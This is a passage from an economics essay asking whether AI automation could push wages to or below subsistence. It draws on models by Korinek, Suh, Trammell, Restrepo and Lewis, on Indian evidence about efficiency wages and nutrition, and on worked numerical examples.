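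But land's share may not stay at 5%. The formula above holds it constant by assuming that other inputs can make up for missing land at a steady rate. If production cannot do without a certain amount of land or energy, the owners of those resources receive a growing share of total income as machines multiply, and in the limit all of it. With a share of 30%, the same 5,000-fold expansion would cut the wage to about a thirteenth of its starting level. Today's data provide little evidence about which case is right, because the economy has never had anywhere near that many machines relative to land.

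Food could become unaffordable much sooner than these figures suggest. In the thousandfold expansion with a land share of 10%, the rent on each hectare rises about 500 times while the wage halves, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Suppose a worker's pay falls from about $160 to $80 a day, and a day's food initially costs $5, of which 50 cents is land rent. If growing that food still took as much land, the rent alone would rise to $250, and the worker could not afford the food.

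This is the extreme case. If farmers could replace land with machinery as easily as other producers can, food would cost no more than before relative to other goods, and the worker's pay would buy half as much food. Farmers would have a strong incentive to try, and many data centres can be built on land that can't be farmed. Still, competing uses of farmland have hurt poor people before. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, and warns that a tiny share of an enormous economy may buy very little if other uses of land drive up the price of food.

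### Where the fall would stop

All these calculations hold technology fixed. At a land share of 10%, doubling the productivity of all inputs would cancel the effect of the thousandfold expansion on the wage. Productivity growing at 1% a year would take about 70 years to double. But better technology also encourages people to build more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a land share of 5%, technical progress of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year. Technology then raises the wage as fast as the expansion lowers it, so the wage stays flat while the economy doubles every four years.

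Owners build machines only while doing so is profitable, which limits how many there are. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what happens in the long run if one resource is fixed and technology stops improving. Investors keep adding machines until each one earns just enough to cover wear and tear and to compensate savers for waiting. A person who does the same work as a machine earns the same amount.

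In their simulations, capital wears out at 10% a year and savers want a return of 4%. At those rates, a machine that costs $100,000 and does one person's job has to earn $14,000 a year, plus the cost of its energy. That would be a very low wage in a rich country, but it is seven times the $2,000 our worker needs to survive. A machine that costs $10,000 has to earn only $1,400, which is less than the worker needs.

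This is a more exact version of Barnett's claim about upkeep. Wages would fall below subsistence by this route only if the world became crowded enough to make land or energy scarce, and if a machine that replaces a person were cheaper to build and run than a person is to feed and house. Barnett gives good reasons to think such machines are possible. How soon anyone could build them for physical work is much less certain, and the 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that far by 2045 depends on that timing.

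### When capital moves away from people

Wages can fall even with constant returns and no shortage of land. People are productive partly because of their tools, and investors may find better uses for their money than tools for people. Trammell and Korinek call technology that lowers wages in this way *labour-depleting*.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 units of capital for each worker. A worker with k units of tools produces √k, split equally between the worker's wage and the owner of the tools. Owners can also put their capital into factories that run without people and earn a fixed return. They move capital until the last unit earns the same in both uses.

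| Return in factories without people | Tools left for each worker | Total output per worker | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 |

If the automatic factories return 5%, they earn owners no more than tools already do, so all the capital stays with the workers. At 10%, owners take away three quarters of the tools. At 50%, output is five times its starting level, and the wage has fallen by 90%. In a real economy, new buildings and power lines might go to data centres and robot factories while offices and workshops fall into disrepair.

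This does not contradict the constant-returns row in the earlier table, because that row treats capital as a single input, whereas here capital has two uses and only one of them helps workers. Progress that makes people with tools more productive tends to raise wages. If capital receives half the income in the part of the economy that employs people, as it does here, that progress has to be faster than progress in the automatic factories for wages to rise. If capital receives a third, it only has to be more than half as fast. Investors choose which technology to develop, and Trammell and Korinek think they would mostly choose the kind that improves machines, because they can build more machines but not more people.

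This route to low wages seems more worrying than crowding, at least in the medium term, because it could happen without machines using up the planet's energy. But technological progress would have to favour machines over workers for a long time, and AI that designs better tools for surgeons or electricians would counteract that.

### The race between automation and capital

In Korinek and Suh's main model, with no fixed resource, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Production consists of many small tasks that are all hard to do without. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. A unit of capital does as much work in an automated task as a worker.

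Suppose there are 10 units of capital per worker. If machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets ten times as much input as each human task. Human work is the bottleneck, so it pays well. As automation spreads, the same capital has to cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, automated and human tasks each get the same amount of input, and human work is no longer scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

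More capital postpones this. With 100 units of capital per worker, human work stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios in which people save and invest as the economy changes.

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with no end | They keep rising as output grows by about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last task |
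| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Once machines can do everything, no amount of saving brings the old wage back. A fixed resource makes the outlook for wages worse. In the first scenario, some tasks always remain for people, but with a resource share of 10%, wages still peak after about 10 years and human work stops being scarce after about 25.

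These wage collapses are large, but they do not reach subsistence. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5 after full automation. The same proportional fall would reduce a $60,000 income to about $21,000, which would be a disaster for many households but is still roughly ten times what a person needs to stay alive.

In their joint survey, Trammell and Korinek raise the objection that even this figure means little, because today's data do not determine the wage after full automation. Economists can only observe how people and machines work together now. In the formula the survey discusses, two unobserved numbers describe how productive human labour is. If the elasticity of substitution today is one half, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, current wages and output depend only on the first number divided by the second, but the wage after full automation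 depends on the two multiplied together. If both numbers are 3, the ratio is 1 and the product is 9. If both are one third, the ratio is still 1, but the product is one ninth. The wage after full automation would therefore be 81 times as high in the first case as in the second, even though the two economies look identical today.

The objection does not undermine the prediction that wages rise at first, as each newly automated task lets people concentrate on those that remain. Trammell and Korinek consider that prediction robust. They also accept that further automation could eventually lower wages, but their model cannot be used to determine the level at which wages would settle.

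### What models from 2026 add

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those whom AI can replace, those who help to build it, and those, such as nurses and managers, who are in neither group. With constant returns to scale, pay for the replaceable group falls in absolute terms as AI improves, because these workers compete with a product whose price keeps dropping. Pay for the people who build AI grows faster than output, and pay for the third group grows in line with output. The average wage can therefore rise while the replaceable group's pay falls towards subsistence. The model assumes that AI never replaces the other two groups, so it describes a transition rather than full automation.

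Barnett's 20-year forecast depends on the pace of change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and output grows by 15% a year. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI and 34% higher in all other occupations, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages stay far above subsistence, so unemployment is a bigger danger to cognitive workers than low pay. Manual workers do so well because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It therefore cannot show what would happen to an electrician's pay once robots could do the wiring.

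Automation could also slow itself by cutting wages too early, because workers' savings help to pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines *breakaway* as the point at which savings from the income of machines and other capital are enough to keep automation going. Falling wages slow automation only before that point.

Breakaway alone does not determine what happens to pay. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a larger stock of artificial workers reduces total labour income if they are close substitutes for people and raises it if they are not. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs are left for people, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Wage statistics would then suggest a healthy floor even though hardly anyone earned a wage.

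### Who would buy the output?

A common objection to forecasts like Barnett's is that firms would stop automating before wages collapsed, because most customers are workers and a collapse would leave nobody able to buy what the machines made.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, Imas imagines an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so total demand is 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but most of them stand idle. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil write that there is no scenario in which most people lose their jobs to machines without huge gains in output. The island is a counterexample if its assumptions hold.

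Imas also gives a numerical example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and prices fall by 30%, output drops by nearly half, because owners spend less of the income that used to go to workers.

For this to happen, the owners must neither spend their money nor invest it. Imas doubts they would do neither, because they would want to buy new products, and owners who want nothing more for themselves could still invest in more machines. But in a version of the example with investment, the share of output invested would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% to keep output at its old level. Imas calls that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in.

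A fully automated economy can keep growing without many customers who live on wages. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, such an economy invests 56% of its output in the long run and grows by 18% a year. Its firms sell largely to other firms, which buy chips, power stations and robots to make more of the same. Whether owners would want to keep expanding it this way depends on their motives, which these models assume.

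A collapse in demand would not put a floor under wages either, because firms with unsold goods hire fewer people, which pushes pay down further. No single firm can fix the problem by keeping its workers, because they spend most of their pay elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this conflict between what is good for one firm and what is good for all of them. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $10 and removes $6 of workers' spending, spread evenly over 100 firms. The firm that automates saves $10 and loses only 6 cents in sales, so it goes ahead, and so do the other 99. The owners could make up for the lost demand by spending at least $6 of each $10 they save, but they would spend it on what they wanted, and the workers would still be without their wages.

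## Could people fall back on working for themselves?

Someone who turns down a badly paid job needs another way to make a living. Through most of history that meant a plot of land, a market stall or a trade, and in poor countries it often still does. An employer who wants to hire self-employed people has to match what they make on their own, so self-employment could put a floor under wages. Lewis built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1954. It explains what keeps such a floor in place and who gains from lowering it.

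### A farm with too many hands

Lewis splits a poor country's economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector uses machinery, buildings and other capital that people can make more of, and it hires workers for profit. The *subsistence sector* is everything else, including family farms, petty trade and odd jobs that need hardly any capital. Ghosh (2007) points out in *The metamorphosis of Lewis's dual economy model* that this is not a split between industry and farming. For example, a plantation belongs to the capitalist sector, while a match seller in the capital city belongs to the subsistence sector.

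Lewis thought the subsistence sector in countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica had far more people than it needed. For example, half the young men who rushed to carry a traveller's bags could have left and all the bags would still have been carried. Economists use the term *surplus labour* for workers who could leave a sector with little or no loss of its output.

Suppose a family of ten works a small farm and shares the harvest equally. The numbers are invented.

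| People on the farm | Harvest (sacks a year) | Added by the last person | Share for each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 88 | 7 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 94 | 6 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 98 | 4 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 100 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The tenth person adds nothing to the harvest and eats 10 sacks of it. A commercial farmer who had to pay each worker 10 sacks would not hire even a sixth, who adds only 7. But families don't hire their own members, and Wang and Piesse (2010), in *The Micro-foundations of Dual Economy Models*, describe the rule on family farms as sharing: nobody goes without food, nobody is unemployed, and everyone gets the average product. They call a worker like the tenth absolute surplus labour, and one like the ninth, who adds something but less than they eat, relative surplus labour.

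If a factory opens nearby, the farm could send it a worker without reducing the harvest, because the tenth person adds nothing to it. The factory would still have to pay at least the equivalent of 10 sacks, since a worker gets that much by staying at home. The farm's average product therefore sets the lowest wage that workers will accept elsewhere, even when their marginal product is zero.

In practice the factory has to pay more than 10 sacks. Lewis put the usual gap between wages and subsistence earnings at 30% or more. Some of it only covers the higher rents and transport costs of towns. The rest may compensate people for giving up an easier-going life, or employers may pay it because experienced workers are more useful than new recruits. Factory workers may also get used to a higher standard of living, which employers come to accept as normal. The gap exists even where there are no trade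 unions. In our farm example, a 30% gap would bring the factory wage to about 13 sacks.

### How the surplus runs out

Suppose the factory weaves cloth. A loom costs 35 sacks, needs one worker and produces cloth worth 20 sacks a year after expenses other than wages. At a wage of 13, the owner keeps 7 sacks per loom, so five looms earn enough in a year to buy a sixth. If the owners reinvest all their profits, looms and jobs grow by 20% a year and double roughly every four years.

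Pay stays at 13 sacks throughout, because there are always more farms with someone to spare. The workers' only gain is that more of them earn 13 instead of 10, and everything else goes to profits. Lewis thought this was how a country went from saving 4 or 5% of its income to saving 12 to 15%, since nearly all saving came out of profits and rents.

The expansion can't continue on these terms forever. If jobs grow faster than the population for long enough, the farms empty. Once the family is down to six, each member gets 14.7 sacks, and nobody will leave for 13. With the usual 30% gap, the factory would have to pay about 19, which is nearly everything a loom earns. Economists call the point when surplus labour runs out and wages start to rise the *Lewis turning point*. Lewis was fairly confident that a country with good conditions for investment would reach it. If it takes 3% of national income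 to create jobs for 1% more people, then investing 12% creates enough jobs for a population growing by 4% a year, and few populations grow that fast.

Wages might start rising before then. When one person leaves the farm, each remaining person's share rises from 10 to 11.1 sacks. Across a whole country, this effect is small at first, and births can cancel it. Farmers may get better seeds, or food may become more expensive relative to cloth. Factory workers may come to expect more of the comforts their employers enjoy. All of these raise wages and leave less profit for new looms.

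### Did the surplus exist?

In 1964, the economist Theodore Schultz tested the theory using the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed about 8% of India's agricultural workforce within months but left the land and animals unharmed. If many of those workers had been surplus, farming should have carried on much as before. Instead, the area sown fell from 265 million acres in 1916–17 to 228 million in 1918–19. Schultz concluded that the data hardly supported the idea that part of the workforce had produced nothing.

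Amartya Sen replied in 1967 that the test was inconclusive. In Lewis's theory, one or two people typically leave a crowded household for jobs, whereas influenza struck some families and districts much harder than others. If ten farms like the one above each lose one person, the harvest is unchanged, but if all ten deaths are on one farm, its fields lie empty until somebody takes them over. Sen also objected that Schultz's last figures, for 1919–20, came before land could have changed hands and before the pandemic was over.

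Schultz's figures support the point about timing. The sown area fell by 14%, more than the loss of 8% of the workers would easily explain, so sickness and disruption among the survivors probably kept land idle too. Dave Donaldson and Daniel Keniston later found in *Dynamics of a Malthusian Economy* that survivors of the epidemic soon brought the vacant land back into use, with no fall in yields. That fits the surplus labour theory better than Schultz's result does, although the survivors may have worked longer hours. Lewis had allowed for this by assuming that those who stayed behind would be willing to work harder.

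Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On the Indonesian islands of Java and Madura, Brown (1987) found that the area under rice and other smallholder crops was generally larger in 1919 than in 1917, despite the influenza deaths. The farms may have had surplus labour or drawn in workers from other trades. *Demographic Shocks and Women's Labor Market Participation*, by Fenske, Gupta and Yuan, found that more women worked in the Indian districts that influenza hit hardest, mainly in services, and that the increase had disappeared by 1931. It suggests that widows needed the money and that wages had risen. If wages did rise, labour was not unlimited at the old rate. A more recent hiring experiment in the Indian state of Odisha, described below, tests this more directly.

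The wage floor does not depend on whether the marginal product of labour is zero. Ghosh stresses that Lewis never considered this essential. His theory requires only that more people are willing to work at the going wage than employers want to hire. If the tenth person on our farm added 3 sacks instead of none, each share would be 10.3 sacks instead of 10, and the factory would have to pay almost the same minimum wage. Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, similarly finds the theory's broad story compelling but says the details have fared less well.

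### Does growth use up the surplus or recreate it?

Karl Marx had expected no such turning point, because he thought capitalism keeps producing a *reserve army* of unemployed people as machines displace workers and large firms ruin small ones. Lewis replied that capital accumulation had in practice reduced the reserve army, so economists had lost interest in what was "theoretically" possible.

Phenomenal World's *Against the Lewis Model* (2026) sides with Marx, who claimed that capitalism would keep replenishing the reserve army of labour, though not that the army would grow without end. Recessions throw people out of work, and rising wages give employers more reason to buy machines. Population growth plays little part in this process. The essay argues that Lewis generalised from an unusual period after the Second World War, when unions were strong and labour was scarce in rich countries.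 The average wage of American production workers almost doubled between 1948 and 1979, but rose only 11% over the next four decades. In Latin America, fast-growing industries soon turned to methods that needed few workers, and people who had lost their land ended up in informal work in the cities. Lewis returned to the subject in 1979 and blamed the persistent surplus of labour on populations growing by 3% a year.

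The Latin American evidence is more damaging to Lewis because it concerns the kind of country he was writing about. Flat pay in the United States is harder to interpret. It could reflect weaker unions, which the essay also emphasises, and a country with 4% unemployment does not obviously have a surplus of workers. But Lewis's reply to Marx relies entirely on past experience. It was reasonable as long as each new machine still needed people to work alongside it, as the looms do in our example.

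### When machines are the unlimited supply

Now suppose an owner can buy a robot that tends a loom and costs the equivalent of 8 sacks a year to build and run. Nobody on the farm will work for 8, so the owner buys robots. Profit per loom rises from 7 sacks to 12, and the number of looms can grow by 34% a year instead of 20%. But the new looms create no jobs, so the farm still has ten people and the turning point never comes.

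*Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* applies Lewis's model to automation and concludes that the supply of "artificial labor", unlike surplus human labour, does not eventually run out, because it does not depend on population growth. In this account, people who lose their jobs to machines either find work that is hard to automate or become unemployed.

So far the family has lost only the chance of a better job, and each member still gets 10 sacks. The farm protects their income but no longer supports any wage, because nobody is working for one. When relatives who used to work in the factory come home, the same 100 sacks must feed more people. Each share falls to 8.3 sacks with twelve people and 7.7 with thirteen, at which point a factory job at 8 sacks pays more. The fallback gets worse as more people need it, until it is no better than the wage set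 by competition from robots.

The same crowding affects informal work in cities. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models an economy like those of Latin America, where about half the workforce is informal and AI comes from abroad. In the model, cheaper AI raises formal employment and wages if it complements formal workers, so the outcome depends largely on how easily it can replace them. The informal sector absorbs workers who lose formal jobs. But if Lewis was right that many markets already had more stalls than their customers needed, it does little to protect earnings, because each new trader mostly takes sales from the others.

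Most people in rich countries have no family farm to go back to. An unemployed accountant in Manchester could set up alone, but potential clients could use AI instead. Self-employed people avoid competing with machines only when they produce for themselves or for others who have agreed to buy from them.

### A zone without AI

In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI because workers could always set up a community without AI and work as they did previously.

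Suppose the average worker earned $50,000 a year before AGI and $40,000 after it. Suppose also that 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce move into the zone.

1. The rest of the economy loses what they were producing. In a competitive market that equals their pay, so the loss is $40 million a year.
2. Inside the zone they work as people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, a small group with the old mix of skills produces as much per person as the old economy did, which comes to $50 million.
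3. Total output has gone up by $10 million. But a competitive economy already arranges production in the most efficient way, so no such gain can exist.

The average wage after AGI therefore can't be below $50,000. This holds even if nobody builds the zone, because as long as somebody could, firms would have to compete with it for workers.

This argument is correct within the model, but as Restrepo acknowledges, it fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone then has to compete with the AI economy for them. People in the zone need fields, water and electricity, and they have to outbid data centres and robot factories for them.

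Suppose our family rents its farm for 10 sacks a year. In the thousandfold expansion described earlier, with land receiving 10% of income, rents rise about 500 times. At the old price of grain, the family would owe 5,000 sacks a year but harvest only 100. If grain became expensive enough for the harvest to cover the rent, the farm could survive, but people without land could not afford to eat.

The zone would also have to be large. A thousand people could not make their own tractors and antibiotics, even though constant returns to scale imply that they could run a modern economy at one-thousandth the size of one with a million people. A zone of 100 million people might manage, but it would need the land and energy of a big country. It would probably also need a border, because many members would buy cheap food from outside if they could, and the zone's farmers would lose their customers.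 Keeping the zone going would then take a government, so the floor it put under wages would be political.

Restrepo gives two answers to the problem of land. AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy, which is plausible for energy but harder to picture for land, though better yields would partly make up for that. He also shows that even if the supply did not expand, the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. People as a whole would be no worse off, he writes, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

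Everyone owns their own labour, but not everyone owns land. Suppose a village has nine households that earn 10 sacks each and a tenth household that owns the land and collects 30 sacks in rent. After AGI, the nine earn 4 sacks each and the landowner collects 200. Total income almost doubles, from 120 sacks to 236, which is consistent with Restrepo's result, but nine of the ten households lose more than half their income.

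### Who gains from a poor fallback

Lewis noticed that employers have a direct interest in keeping the subsistence sector poor. If someone takes half the family's land and the harvest drops to 60 sacks, each of the ten gets 6. With the usual gap, the factory wage falls from 13 to about 8, and the owner's profit per loom rises from 7 sacks to 12, which is as much as the robot saved.

Lewis wrote that plantation owners had no wish to see peasants get better seeds or techniques, and that they often helped to drive peasants off their land. He accused every imperial power in modern Africa of impoverishing the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people to work for capitalist employers. A cash tax works even on a family that grows all its own food, because someone has to earn the money. In Japan, which was not a colony, farm productivity doubled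 between 1880 and 1910, but higher rents and taxes took much of the gain away from farmers, which also held down wages in industry.

Lewis mentioned this only in passing, but his critics think it should have been central to his account. Phenomenal World cites a 1970 article by Giovanni Arrighi on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Arrighi found that labour there was scarce from 1903 to 1920. Lewis's model fitted only briefly, in the 1920s, after a long campaign to take land from Africans and turn them into wage workers. In Brazil, too, most rural people came to depend on wages only from the 1960s, when mechanised farms, with state support, pushed peasants onto smaller and poorer plots. John Sender similarly criticises the idea that higher wages alone draw people out of the subsistence sector.

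These cases are good evidence that the fallback supported wages, since employers and governments are unlikely to have worked so hard to weaken it if it had made no difference. They also show that it gave little protection to people who could not defend their title to the land.

Full automation would remove one reason to impoverish farmers, because an owner with robots gains nothing from making them desperate for work. But the land itself might be worth far more, which would give owners more reason to take it. The owner of an automated mine also wouldn't need the people he dispossessed to stay alive and work for him, as a colonial mine owner did.

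### Servants and retainers

People without land might still live off those who have it. Lewis observed that in overpopulated countries many employers paid workers who produced almost nothing. In Barbados, 16% of the population was in domestic service. Businesses kept "messengers" who waited outside office doors or in the courtyard. Servants brought prestige, and good manners required people to offer as much employment as they could afford. Even in a severe slump, an employer was expected to keep his workers, because the only other help for the unemployed was the charity of relatives.

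This is a sort of wage floor, and cheap robots would not necessarily remove it, because the employer was never paying for the work. If a few people owned most of the compute, they could certainly afford large households of retainers. But the custom Lewis described depended on employers knowing their dependants and having neighbours who would think badly of them for turning people out, whereas a shareholder in a data centre may never meet anyone whose job it replaced.

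Lewis also left these employers out of his account of growth. He argued that the capitalists who expand an economy are more commercially minded and hire only workers who bring in at least as much as their wage. An economy is likely to support fewer retainers as such capitalists own more of it.

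## Would employers choose to pay more than they have to?

The employers Lewis saw in Barbados kept servants partly for prestige. An employer who cares only about profit may also pay more than the lowest wage anyone would accept, because higher pay can make people work so much harder or better that each unit of work costs less. An *efficiency wage* is a wage above the market-clearing level that an employer pays for this reason. Where this effect is strong, people without jobs can't get hired by offering to work for less, so pay has a floor even without a law or union.

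### When low pay makes labour expensive

The oldest version of the theory is about food. Harvey Leibenstein proposed it in 1957 with poor countries in mind, and James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz developed it in the 1970s. Bliss and Stern's *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition* (1978) cites a United Nations estimate that a man weighing 65 kg needs 3,000 calories a day, of which 2,600 maintain his body and 400 fuel moderate activity. If he eats a tenth less, he loses three quarters of his energy for activity, unless he burns his own fat and muscle to make up the difference.

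Suppose a landless labourer lives entirely on wages and spends all of them on food. The table uses invented numbers to show how much work the labourer can do in a day at different wages.

| Daily wage (rupees) | Units of work done | Cost per unit of work (rupees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 91 |

Employers pay least per unit of work at a wage of 80 rupees. If a village has 100 labourers and its farms need 60 units of work a day, the farms can get that work from all 100 people at 60 rupees each, for 6,000 rupees, or from 60 people at 80 rupees each, for 4,800. The other 40 would willingly work for 60 rupees, but on that wage they would be too weak to be worth hiring. Economists call this *labour rationing*, meaning that employable people want work at the going wage and cannot get it. The wage has a floor at 80 rupees, but the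 floor doesn't help the 40 people without a job.

### What a cheap machine does to this floor

Now suppose a machine can do a unit of work for 50 rupees. A person costs at least 80 rupees per unit whatever the wage, so the farmers use machines. Labourers can't save their jobs by accepting a wage of 50 rupees, because they would then do only about 0.4 units of work, which comes to 125 rupees per unit.

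In Restrepo's model, people who compete with a machine can always keep working if they accept a wage equal to what the machine costs for the same work. That assumes they work equally well at any wage. If they work less well when paid less, employers stop hiring them once the machine costs less than the efficiency wage. If that wage is 80 rupees per unit of work, for example, farmers hire people at 80 or more while the machine costs more than 80, and hire nobody once it costs less. Wage records would therefore never show pay below 80.

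Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply this idea to automation. If the marginal product of low-skilled workers fell below their cost of living, employers could not simply pay them less, because people who can't provide for themselves don't stay productive. These workers would become unemployed unless the government provided basic services. In a rich country, the threshold would probably depend more on housing and transport than on food, because someone who can't afford to live within reach of a job will not do it well.

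If the theory is right, the below-subsistence wages that Barnett forecasts could last only for workers who had something else to live on.

### Why people with property would get the jobs

How much work a labourer can do depends on how well they eat, whether their wage or other income pays for the food. Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray built a theory of unemployment on this. Someone whose land brings in 20 rupees a day can eat as well on a wage of 60 as a landless labourer can on 80. Both do the same amount of work, but the one with land costs the employer less. Someone with 30 rupees from land can do the same work for 50. People with a little land therefore undercut those who have none, although the landless need the jobs more.

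Suppose a machine costs 65 rupees per unit of work, and there are two workers, one with 40 rupees a day from land and one with nothing. Only the landowner gets a job. If half the land goes to the other worker, each has 20 rupees a day, can do a unit of work for 60, and gets a job. *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment* (Dasgupta and Ray, 1987) shows that some transfers of this kind raise total output while reducing undernourishment and unemployment. The result holds for economies whose total assets are neither large nor small. In a very poor economy, assets may be too few to get everyone over the threshold, and in a rich one most people may already be over it.

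The same arithmetic applies to shares in AI companies. People whose dividends cover their living costs are never too poor to employ, and they can take a job at 50 rupees, or even at 10. If everyone had such dividends, nobody would be excluded from work by hunger, but the wage floor of 80 rupees would disappear too. If only some people had them, they would also have a better chance of getting the remaining jobs.

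That advantage is limited because people with large dividends have little reason to work for 10 rupees. The cheapest people to hire would be those who have enough to live on but are not rich enough to turn down low-paid work.

### Does hunger hold wages up in practice?

An employer gains from raising pay only if the amount of work rises by a larger percentage than the wage. In the table, raising the wage from 60 to 80 rupees increases pay by a third and work by two thirds. Researchers have mostly found much smaller effects. Kumar, Singh and colleagues review the evidence in *Calorie Consumption and Wages* (2025), and cite John Strauss's 1986 estimate that 10% more calories raised farm output in Sierra Leone by about 3.3%. By that estimate, if an employer raised pay by 10% and the worker ate 10% more as a result, each unit of work would cost about 6.5% more.

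Workers who got a 10% raise would eat less than 10% more, because they would share the money with their families and spend some of it on better-tasting food or other things. Schofield (2014), in *The Economic Costs of Low Caloric Intake*, cites estimates that calorie intake commonly rises by 1 to 5% when income rises by 10%. Combined with Strauss's figure, this implies that a 10% raise would produce between 0.3 and 1.7% more work. Swamy (1997), in *A simple test of the nutrition-based efficiency wage model*, used data from rural India and also found that a wage cut would lower the cost per unit of work. This counts against the theory, which was meant to explain wages in places like rural India.

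Shankar Subramanian and Angus Deaton calculated in 1996, using Indian data, that the calories needed for a day's activity cost less than 5% of the daily wage. Employers could therefore have cut pay a long way before workers could no longer afford enough food to do the job.

Anil Deolalikar's 1988 study followed the same people in rural south India over time. Changes in their calorie intake did not predict changes in their wages, but the wages of people who lost weight tended to fall. Deolalikar took this to mean that lasting undernourishment reduces productivity and a brief shortage of food does not. *Working to eat, eating to work*, a commentary from r.i.c.e., which researches health in India, suggests instead that survey data on calories may be too inaccurate to reveal a link, or that disease may have caused both the weight loss and the drop in productivity.

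Physiology also contributes to the delay. By Bliss and Stern's figures, someone who is 300 calories short each day loses a little under 2 kg a month, which an employer who hires by the day may not notice. Even an employer who did notice would have little reason to pay more, since much of the benefit would go to whoever hired the worker next month. Bliss and Stern, who had spent part of 1974 and 1975 studying the north Indian village of Palanpur, found the relation between food and work extremely difficult to determine. They thought the best available test of the wage theory was to compare its predictions informally with what they had seen there.

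Kumar and colleagues had far more data, from a national survey of Indian households in 2011–12. They estimate that eating 10% more calories raises daily wages by 2.5%. Because higher wages also let people buy more food, they try to isolate the effect of calories by predicting calorie intake from food prices, household spending per person and the education of the head of the household. This works only if those three things are related to wages only through calories, which isn't true of household spending because wages pay for much of it.

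It is also odd that the estimated wage gain is only 1% in simple manual jobs but 3.3% in all others, since food energy should matter most in manual work. Even if the estimate of 2.5% is right, it is far too small to stop an employer from cutting pay.

Schofield provides the best evidence that food affects work. For five weeks, 211 thin cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai visited the study's office every day. Half, chosen at random, received some cash and 700 calories of snacks, while the others received the same total value in cash. By the last week, the drivers who got the snacks were working about 12% more and earning about 9% more than the rest. They also earned about 10% more on physical and mental tasks in the office. The drivers worked for themselves, so the trial could test whether food makes people more productive, but not whether employers take this into account when they set wages.

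Schofield's other study looked at farming during Ramadan, when rural Muslims in India eat about 700 fewer calories a day. When the fast overlapped with sowing or harvesting, crop production fell by enough to imply that fasting people were 20 to 40% less productive. Thirst and lack of sleep could have contributed, but production also fell when sowing or harvesting came just after Ramadan. People recover from thirst and lost sleep within days, but often take weeks to recover from undereating.

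The Ramadan result favours the theory more than the wage studies do. People who were fasting ate 1,500 to 1,600 calories a day, roughly 30% less than usual, and their productivity seems to have fallen by a similar proportion. A quarter of Indians regularly ate less than 1,625 calories a day at the time, so productivity may depend heavily on food at intakes that are not rare.

Even so, raising wages is a poor way to get workers to eat more. In Schofield's survey, more than three quarters of respondents either thought an extra meal a day would not increase their work and earnings or had no opinion. IGC's *Low caloric intake and poverty among cycle-rickshaw peddlers in India* suggests that people expect no benefit because eating more than usual makes them sluggish at first. The extra calories cost less than 5% of a driver's daily income. An employer with hungry staff would do better to serve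 lunch than to raise pay, and serving lunch does not put a floor under wages.

The link between food and work still holds, and there may be a threshold close to starvation. Ordinary wages in India were well above any such threshold when these studies took place. If automation pushed wages down that far, employers might keep some people's pay just high enough for them to work, but only if a machine could not do the job for less.

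### Paying people enough to fear dismissal

Most people in rich countries can work well on less than they earn, but they may not work hard when nobody is watching. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), employers deal with this by paying enough to make the job worth keeping. The condition for this to work involves six quantities.

- e is what a year of effort costs the worker, in money.
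- z is a person's yearly income when out of work.
- q is how many times a year, on average, the employer would catch someone who slacks.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons. If jobs last five years on average, b is 0.2.
- u is the unemployment rate.
- r is the rate at which workers discount the future.

The reasoning goes as follows, in the version set out by Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture notes.

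1. Someone who slacks saves e a year and risks losing the job at a rate of q. Slacking is not worthwhile if q times the value of the job is at least e, where the value of the job means how much better off a person is with it than without it.
2. The yearly gain from having the job is w − e − z, where w is the wage. To get the value of the job, divide that gain by r + b + a, where a is the rate at which unemployed people find work. If new jobs are easy to find, a is high and losing the current one matters less.
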